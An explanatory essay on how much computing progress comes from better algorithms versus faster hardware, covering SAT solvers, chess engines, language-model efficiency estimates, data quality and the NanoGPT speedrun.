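The new machine helped some solvers much more than others. Siege, from 2003, solved 37 problems on the old machine and 93 on the new one, while Grasp, from 1996, improved only from 73 to 76. MapleSat, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved 77 on the old machine, fewer than either of the other new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

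They also tested several solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote them all in the same style, without special programming tricks. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the method from the quality of the code. His program for an early method solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one, so 20 years of hardware progress didn't help it. His program for the method behind modern solvers, which learns from dead ends in its search, went from 31 to 98, a gain of 67, so the hardware's contribution depended on which program ran on it.

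In this comparison, the old solvers had some help from newer software, because both machines ran modern operating systems and used modern compilers. Fichte and colleagues also warned that the result might not carry over to other problems or solvers.

Similar tests exist for linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints, and for mixed-integer programming, a harder version in which some quantities must be whole numbers. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Koch and colleagues found in 2022 that computers had become about 20 times as fast over two decades, while algorithms had improved about 9-fold for linear programming and 50-fold for mixed-integer programming. The logarithmic formula attributes 42% of the progress in linear programming and 57% of the progress in mixed-integer programming to algorithms.

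Hernandez and Brown describe a longer series for mixed-integer programming, in which software on fixed hardware doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. That is 19 doublings, compared with 10 or 11 from Moore's law, so algorithms account for about 65% of the total. The person who ran the test had a commercial interest in the result, as chief executive of a company that sells one of the solvers. But the test stopped each attempt after 30,000 seconds, which made the early solvers look faster than they were and so understated the gain.

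### Old and new chess programs

In 2021 the researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for similar experiments in chess. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divided progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third part resembles the joint gain in the SAT experiment. Christiano proposed two measurements to separate it from the first:

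- Run the old program on its original hardware, and find how little compute the new program needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old program was built for.
- Run the new program on modern hardware, and find how much compute the old program needs to beat it. This measures the same improvement plus adaptation to bigger computers.

If both gave the same ratio, A would be the same at both levels of play, as the share formula assumes.

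Hippke (2020) had already tried the first kind of test in *Measuring hardware overhang*, slowing down Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs, by limiting how many positions it could examine. Hippke estimated that on an ordinary 1994 PC, Stockfish 8 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), used measured Stockfish speeds instead of general ratings of processor speed, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. The PC programs of the time reached that level only in about 2006, so modern software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

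The follow-up also shows how much the value of extra compute depends on the starting point:

| Positions examined per move | Elo | Elo lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3,288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 35 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 175 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

Doubling compute adds over 20 times as many Elo points at the bottom of the table as at the top. The split of Elo gains between algorithms and compute therefore depends heavily on the years covered, because early programs ran on slow machines, where each doubling added many points.

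For a test in the other direction, Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish. The algorithmic share is

log 32 ÷ (log 32 + log 8) = 5 ÷ (5 + 3) = 62.5%.

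Hippke also divided the credit in Elo. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute added 189 points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a rating list that included many programs and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, where matches between versions of the same program exaggerate the difference. Compute therefore explains 30% to 50% of the progress, and algorithms explain the rest.

This calculation credits compute first, and crediting the algorithm first could give a quite different split. Stockfish 8 lost only 62 points over its first three halvings of compute, an eightfold cut. If Stockfish 13 is equally insensitive to compute, adopting the new program first would leave 62 points for compute, or 10% to 16% of the total. Hippke tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less, so the results could also differ at tournament speed.

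Over longer periods, old programs may be unable to catch up at all. *The future of computer chess* (syzygy, 2025), a post on a computer-chess forum, discusses a test of Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, against Stockfish from 2020 on the same hardware. Fruit lost badly despite having 1,000 times as much thinking time. At that level of play, A is therefore greater than 1,000 by an unknown amount.

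According to Erdil and Besiroglu, a 2022 study by Tom Adamczewski compared chess programs at a fixed processor speed and found that hardware had been about twice as important as software over the history of computer chess. That attributes about a third of the progress to algorithms, which is half their share in Hippke's 2013 to 2021 comparison. The studies probably differ partly because Adamczewski's covers a longer period, including the years when extra compute helped most.

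### Estimates for whole fields

In most fields, no experiment has run both old and new programs on both old and new machines. In the six fields that Grace examined in 2013, gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms contributed about a third to a half of the combined gains. Her results for chess and Go were consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress in each.

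For these games, the result depends heavily on how much progress Grace attributed to hardware and subtracted from the total. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year for four decades. Players on computer-chess forums believed that doubling a processor's speed added about 60 Elo. With one doubling every two years, hardware would account for 30 of the 50 points gained each year. But when a Swedish rating list changed its machines in 2008, Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 points to the doubled processor speed, after allowing for extra cores and a newer operating system. At that rate, hardware would account for at most 15 of the 50 points.

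The choice of fields and problems also affects the results. Grace warned that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly, and this effect can be large, as in SAT solving. In SAT competitions, which set their problems in advance, performance improved by 5% to 15% a year. A researcher who picked problems afterwards to illustrate progress listed one whose solving time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001.

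Erdil and Besiroglu cite a broader survey by Sherry and Thompson of 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Sherry and Thompson grouped algorithms into families by the problem they solve, and found little or no improvement in about half of the families. The families that did improve usually kept pace with Moore's law or beat it, at least on problems of moderate size. Image classification, chess and SAT solving all belong to the half that improved, so the shares of progress credited to algorithms in those areas are probably too high for computing in general.

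### When compute helps to find the algorithm

All these methods treat algorithms and compute as separate causes, but researchers use compute to find algorithms. Hernandez and Brown credit the computer search behind EfficientNet's design with a 1.8-fold gain over ShuffleNet, but EfficientNet's training compute doesn't include the compute spent on that search. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, and recent versions evaluate positions with a neural network, which also takes compute to train. If researchers could not have made these discoveries without cheap computing, part of the credit in A belongs to compute.

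Christiano raised this problem for chess. Programs can use tables of solved endgames and rules learned from huge numbers of games, and counting these as software overstates what human research achieved. Christiano wanted to exclude them if producing them took more compute than the old program's developers had available, or at least to measure their effect. Hippke estimated that large endgame tables add about 50 Elo and thought opening books had little effect, so neither explains much of the progress since the 1990s, though the neural networks in newer programs may matter more.

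A commenter on Christiano's proposal made a stronger version of the argument using Go. KataGo, a neural-network program, plays at about 2,300 Elo on a single CPU core with almost no search, a level that older programs can't reach even on large clusters. The commenter attributed this to new hardware that made it practical to train large networks, and said the algorithms were relatively old. If the finished program were tested on an old machine, nearly all of the gain would appear to come from software.

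One reply is that compute and algorithms influence each other. OpenAI points out that more efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments for the same money, much as extra compute does. According to OpenAI, adding more GPUs to a training run between 2014 and 2016 brought diminishing returns, which limited the value of very large runs. New training methods then helped raise that limit, so part of the 300,000-fold growth in C depended on better algorithms. It isn't obvious whether the share credited to algorithms or the share credited to compute would rise if someone could trace every discovery to its causes.

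How to divide the credit also depends on what the shares are for. A method that took a large computer to discover can still run on a small one, as Stockfish 8 would have on a PC from 1997. The origin of today's methods is therefore irrelevant to estimating what a given machine can do with them, but it matters a great deal for estimating how fast algorithms would have improved if compute had stopped growing in 2012. Experiments with finished programs can't establish that rate, because they don't show which of the new programs researchers could have developed on the old machines.

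Christiano was interested in the related question of how much AI systems would improve if far more effort went into research. The commenter thought chess offered little evidence about this, because training neural networks is so different from earlier programming. Christiano replied that returns to research in one field are still some evidence about returns in another. If doubling research effort had doubled performance in several fields, neural networks would probably show a similar pattern.

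## What language models show about scale

The compute used to train the largest language models grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, so the assumption that a method saves the same factor of compute at every scale matters a lot. If a method saves more in larger runs, buying more chips produces gains that look like algorithmic progress.

### The eight-month estimate

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token of a text. They collected published results on standard test texts, tested 25 models themselves, and had all the necessary information for 231 models.

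They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

They then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each year. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model with the same parameters and data, the fit attributes the difference to this growth. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

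1 ÷ halving time for compute = 1 ÷ doubling time for effective N + 1 ÷ doubling time for effective D

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

The fitted halving time was 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula. Pooling the ten best gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. A halving time of 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold gain per year.

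The intervals are wide partly because researchers adopted better methods and bigger budgets at the same time. Hardly anyone trained an old type of model with a lot of compute, so there is little evidence about how well one would have done. The formula also treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that correcting for such biases might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

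Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. With a million-fold increase in physical compute, the logarithmic share formula gives algorithms 42% of the credit. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley shares for pairs of models, which gave algorithms less, between 5% and 40%:

| From | To | More parameters and data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
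| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 (2021) | 93% | 7% |

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.

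Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure. They observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and they warned that some innovations might work only at large scale. They also tried formulas in which the exponents α and β change over time, so that newer methods benefit more from extra compute. These fitted almost as well as the main formula, so the historical data can't establish whether methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

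### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), the activation function and the way the network represents word order. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

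Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, gives 21.7. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer directly with an LSTM, the saving was only 7.9-fold, so some of the improvements must overlap. They then added estimates from other papers for changes they hadn't tested:

7.9 × 2 (mixture-of-experts) × 3 (better data) × 1.6 (better tokenisers) ≈ 76

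A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, and a tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens. Even with these generous additions, the total is about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar test on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three widely used improvements together reduced the compute needed about 3.5-fold, compared with 10- to 50-fold for the Transformer at large scale. Some methods don't help small models. Multi-query attention, for instance, reduces the memory a model needs, which became valuable only when models grew large enough for memory to be a constraint.

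### When the saving grows with compute

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with an old method and 15 points with a new one, and that both score zero with one unit of compute:

old score = 10 × log₁₀(compute)

new score = 15 × log₁₀(compute)

| Compute | Old score | New score | Compute the old method needs to match the new score | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | 10-fold |
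| 10,000 | 40 | 60 | 1 million | 100-fold |
| 1 million | 60 | 90 | 1 billion | 1,000-fold |

Suppose a laboratory moves from the old method with 100 units of compute to the new method with 1 million, a 10,000-fold increase. At 100 units, the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10, and the share formula attributes 20% of the progress to algorithms. At 1 million units, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1,000, and the share rises to 43%.

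Now suppose the laboratory had already adopted the new method when it had 100 units, and has only bought more chips since then. Its saving relative to the old method has grown from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, so the formula attributes a third of the progress to algorithms, even though nobody improved them during that period. If the new method is the baseline instead, the algorithmic share is zero. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) makes this objection to the eight-month estimate, arguing that it mostly counts the one-time switch to Transformers over and over as models grow.

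Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's compute savings grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the fitted lines gives a 77-fold saving at the compute budgets of 2017 and a 352-fold saving at those of 2023. The lines for a modern Transformer and one without the later improvements were almost parallel, however, so those improvements save about the same factor at any size.

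They also identified a second saving that depends on scale. Under an influential 2020 rule, developers with more compute would spend most of it on larger networks and relatively little on more text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that both should grow at the same rate, which matters more for larger runs. These are Gundlach and colleagues' estimates at 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Saving | Share of the total, in logarithms |
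|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total gain from new algorithms has been about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years. A researcher with a small budget has therefore gained far less from new algorithms than a large laboratory has.

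Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap with the earlier estimate at 6.5-fold, which better data, tokenisers or many small innovations might explain. But the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold covers 2014 to 2023, while theirs starts in 2012. Extending the earlier trend over the same 11 years would give about 93,000-fold, and a 28-fold gap.

The 352-fold figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates by five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold rather than 3,360-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments are good evidence that the saving grows with compute, but they only weakly support an exact figure for the largest models.

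The rate of progress also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers scaled up with the compute budgets of notable models, which grow about 4.1-fold a year. The compute efficiency of these Transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. By the share formula, algorithms account for 26% of the progress in the first case and none in the second.

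*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7.4-billion-parameter model using a technique called model growth matches the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with about one-twentieth of the compute. The model's advantage increases with scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a halt in compute growth might not slow algorithmic progress, even if most of the gains depend on scale. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected larger runs. With fixed compute budgets, they might have looked for methods that help at a fixed size. Past data can't show how many they would have found.

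### Estimates from benchmarks

Predicting text well is only a proxy for being useful, and developers now judge models mainly on benchmarks. The best models get nearly everything right on most benchmarks within a year or two of their release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. Two models can be compared on this scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, because other models' scores connect the benchmarks.

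They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta trained models of different sizes in the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

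e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 per year.

The result depends heavily on k. Using k from the first two Llama generations gives 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while using k from Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Llama 3.1 has a lower k, which means that extra compute helped less, so more of the progress is attributed to algorithms. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Tracking the models with the best b at each date, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate to 9-fold.

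*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Its formula also keeps k constant over time, so it can't detect the change in slope that Gundlach and colleagues found.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses their scores on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, to separate progress shared by all developers from the advantages of individual companies. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

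They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold between the best models at the start and end of their data. With a 7.5-fold gain from algorithms and a 5,000-fold increase in compute, the algorithms' share is 19%. But the best early model in their data is Llama 2 70B, even though OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, so the 5,000-fold increase probably overstates how much compute grew at the actual frontier. If compute had grown 5-fold a year instead, the same 7.5-fold gain would give algorithms a share of about 44%.

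### Catching up with earlier models

Estimates of algorithmic progress can measure either catch-up progress or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier progress is how much a leading laboratory can improve its models with a fixed amount of compute.

Catch-up is easier to measure. An analyst picks a capability level, finds the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fits a line through these records. For models from 2023 to 2025, scored on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, this method gives a median efficiency gain of 16-fold a year across capability levels and a weighted average of almost 60-fold.

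Critics object that the method is unreliable because the rates at individual levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. Some levels have only two or three record-setting models, so a single inefficient model at the start can make progress look extremely fast. Critics named Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 as likely examples. Removing both reduces the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold, so they don't explain the whole result. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that is a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

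Other objections apply even to a well-fitted line. Newer developers may train specifically for the benchmarks, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, so part of the computing they need has moved from training to use.

Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because later developers have a finished model to learn from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the language model BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist before DistilBERT could learn from it.

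Mertens and colleagues' data show a similar difference. Shared progress reduced the compute needed 7.5-fold, while the smallest amount of compute that reached a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold among all developers. The two larger figures are based only on the most efficient models, so they also reflect the best companies' methods and any training aimed at the test.

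### How much comes from better data

Most of these estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress, because they can't separate the two. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most of the gain.

Anson Ho took up this argument in an Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026. His best guess for total progress, including the stages after pre-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. A 10-fold yearly gain would compound to about a million-fold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models do not differ much in design. Ho thinks better data and savings that grow with compute both help explain this. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. He notes that models had kept improving over the previous year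 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than savings that depend on scale.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a public model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined reduction.

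Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the savings in compute don't multiply. Multiplying them would give 12 × 3.7 = 44-fold, whereas the measured joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap between model components.

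The balance may differ in large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they can learn so little, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many model improvements also matter mainly because they make large runs possible, a benefit that small experiments don't show. Patel and Han tested models on fairly easy multiple-choice questions and didn't study synthetic data.

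Part of the gain from data may come from how the text is used rather than from its quality. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) points out that OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while modern replications train on more text and go through it once. He estimates that if the amount of text had stayed the same, better text would have reduced the compute needed only 2- to 4-fold from 2019 to 2024.

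### Present-day shares

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about 5-fold a year. The share formula then gives these results:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed language-modelling loss, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 41% |
| Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 53% |
| Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold | 59% |
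| Catch-up, median | 16-fold | 63% |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60-fold | 72% |

"Algorithmic" gains here include those from better data. Bengio and colleagues put annual gains in algorithmic efficiency at 2- to 6-fold, which corresponds to an algorithmic share of 30% to 53%.

The last two rows probably don't belong in the calculation. The 5-fold growth in compute describes the largest training runs, while the catch-up rates describe how much less compute smaller runs need to repeat what larger ones have already done. Multiplying 5 by 16 would give 80-fold annual growth in the leading laboratories' effective compute, but only if the methods that save compute when repeating a result save as much in a run that goes beyond existing results. Distillation doesn't, because a laboratory with the most capable model has no better model to copy.

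An algorithmic share of 30% to 60% is a reasonable summary of the estimates meant to measure the frontier. But if most of the saving depends on scale, part of that share would disappear once compute stopped growing, and 41% would overstate the share of progress that would continue without more chips.

### The NanoGPT speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Every run uses eight H100 GPUs, so training times can be compared without converting between hardware. The main contest uses models of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and a fixed source of text. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, and published the code for each of the 77 records.

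A program can take less time on the same hardware by doing fewer operations or by doing them faster. Gundlach used AI models to estimate how many operations (FLOP) each record run used. The number of operations fell almost as much as the time did, so faster execution accounts for only about 1.1-fold of the 31-fold speedup. In this contest, a graph of FLOP would have shown nearly all of the progress.

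That may be because the first entry already used well-optimised code. For the years before the contest, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with a 2024 replication that cost $672. Hardware had become about 10 times cheaper per operation, and the replication used about a third of the operations:

$43,000 to $50,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 3 ≈ $1,400 to $1,700

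The actual cost was less than half of that, which leaves a factor of 2 to 2.5 for faster software and better use of the chips. The inputs are rough, so the true factor could be close to 1 or considerably higher. Gundlach also notes that Whitfill found larger gains from faster execution, though these were still smaller than the gains from fewer operations.

Faster execution can also lead to double counting. Byrnes imagines a company that buys more chips and sees its utilisation drop from 60% to 40% before its engineers restore it to 60%. If an analyst counts the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, multiplying the two overstates the company's gain.

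A newer replication, nanochat, matches GPT-2's benchmark performance for $73, about 1/600 of the original cost. Byrnes roughly guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6-fold, better data 8-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold and faster execution 2.5-fold. By this guess, data accounts for about a third of the reduction on a logarithmic scale, and learning algorithms for about a quarter. Byrnes did not test this breakdown, so it shows only that such a split is plausible.

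The yearly rate in the speedrun depends on the starting date. FLOP fell about 28-fold in 22 months, or about 6-fold a year. Gundlach instead spreads this fall over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019, which gives 1.6-fold a year. The longer period is better for estimating progress in the field, because the first entry used an old design and many early records applied techniques already published by other researchers. Across all the records, imported techniques contributed 6.7-fold, adapted ones 3-fold and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. When Gundlach also includes better data, the rate is about 2.2-fold a year.

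If algorithms improved 1.6-fold a year while compute grew 5-fold, algorithms would account for only 23% of progress. However, the 1.6-fold rate is for small models and leaves out savings that appear only at scale. The speedrun's improvements give about the same savings, or slightly smaller ones, in larger versions of GPT-2. Some of the tricks are unlikely to work in bigger models, but the Muon optimiser, which came from the contest, has since been used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

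### What it costs to find an improvement

In July 2026, researchers used the speedrun to compare AI agents with human contributors by cost. They defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which spending on the agent or on people would produce the same speedup. Below that budget, spending on the agent produces a larger speedup.

Based on interviews with two leading contributors, people need an estimated 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which is roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then started from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up on retesting. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, with horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about half of those gains,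 and rejected others as too closely tuned to the exact target.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If people could find a 1% speedup for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The results may also understate what current agents can do, because by September 2026 newer models, led by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, topped the capability index in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

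GPU experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agents' searches. At a 2024 rental price of $3.44 per H100-hour, the 78th record's training run costs about 65 cents. An agent could spend $10,000 looking for a way to shorten that run by a second.
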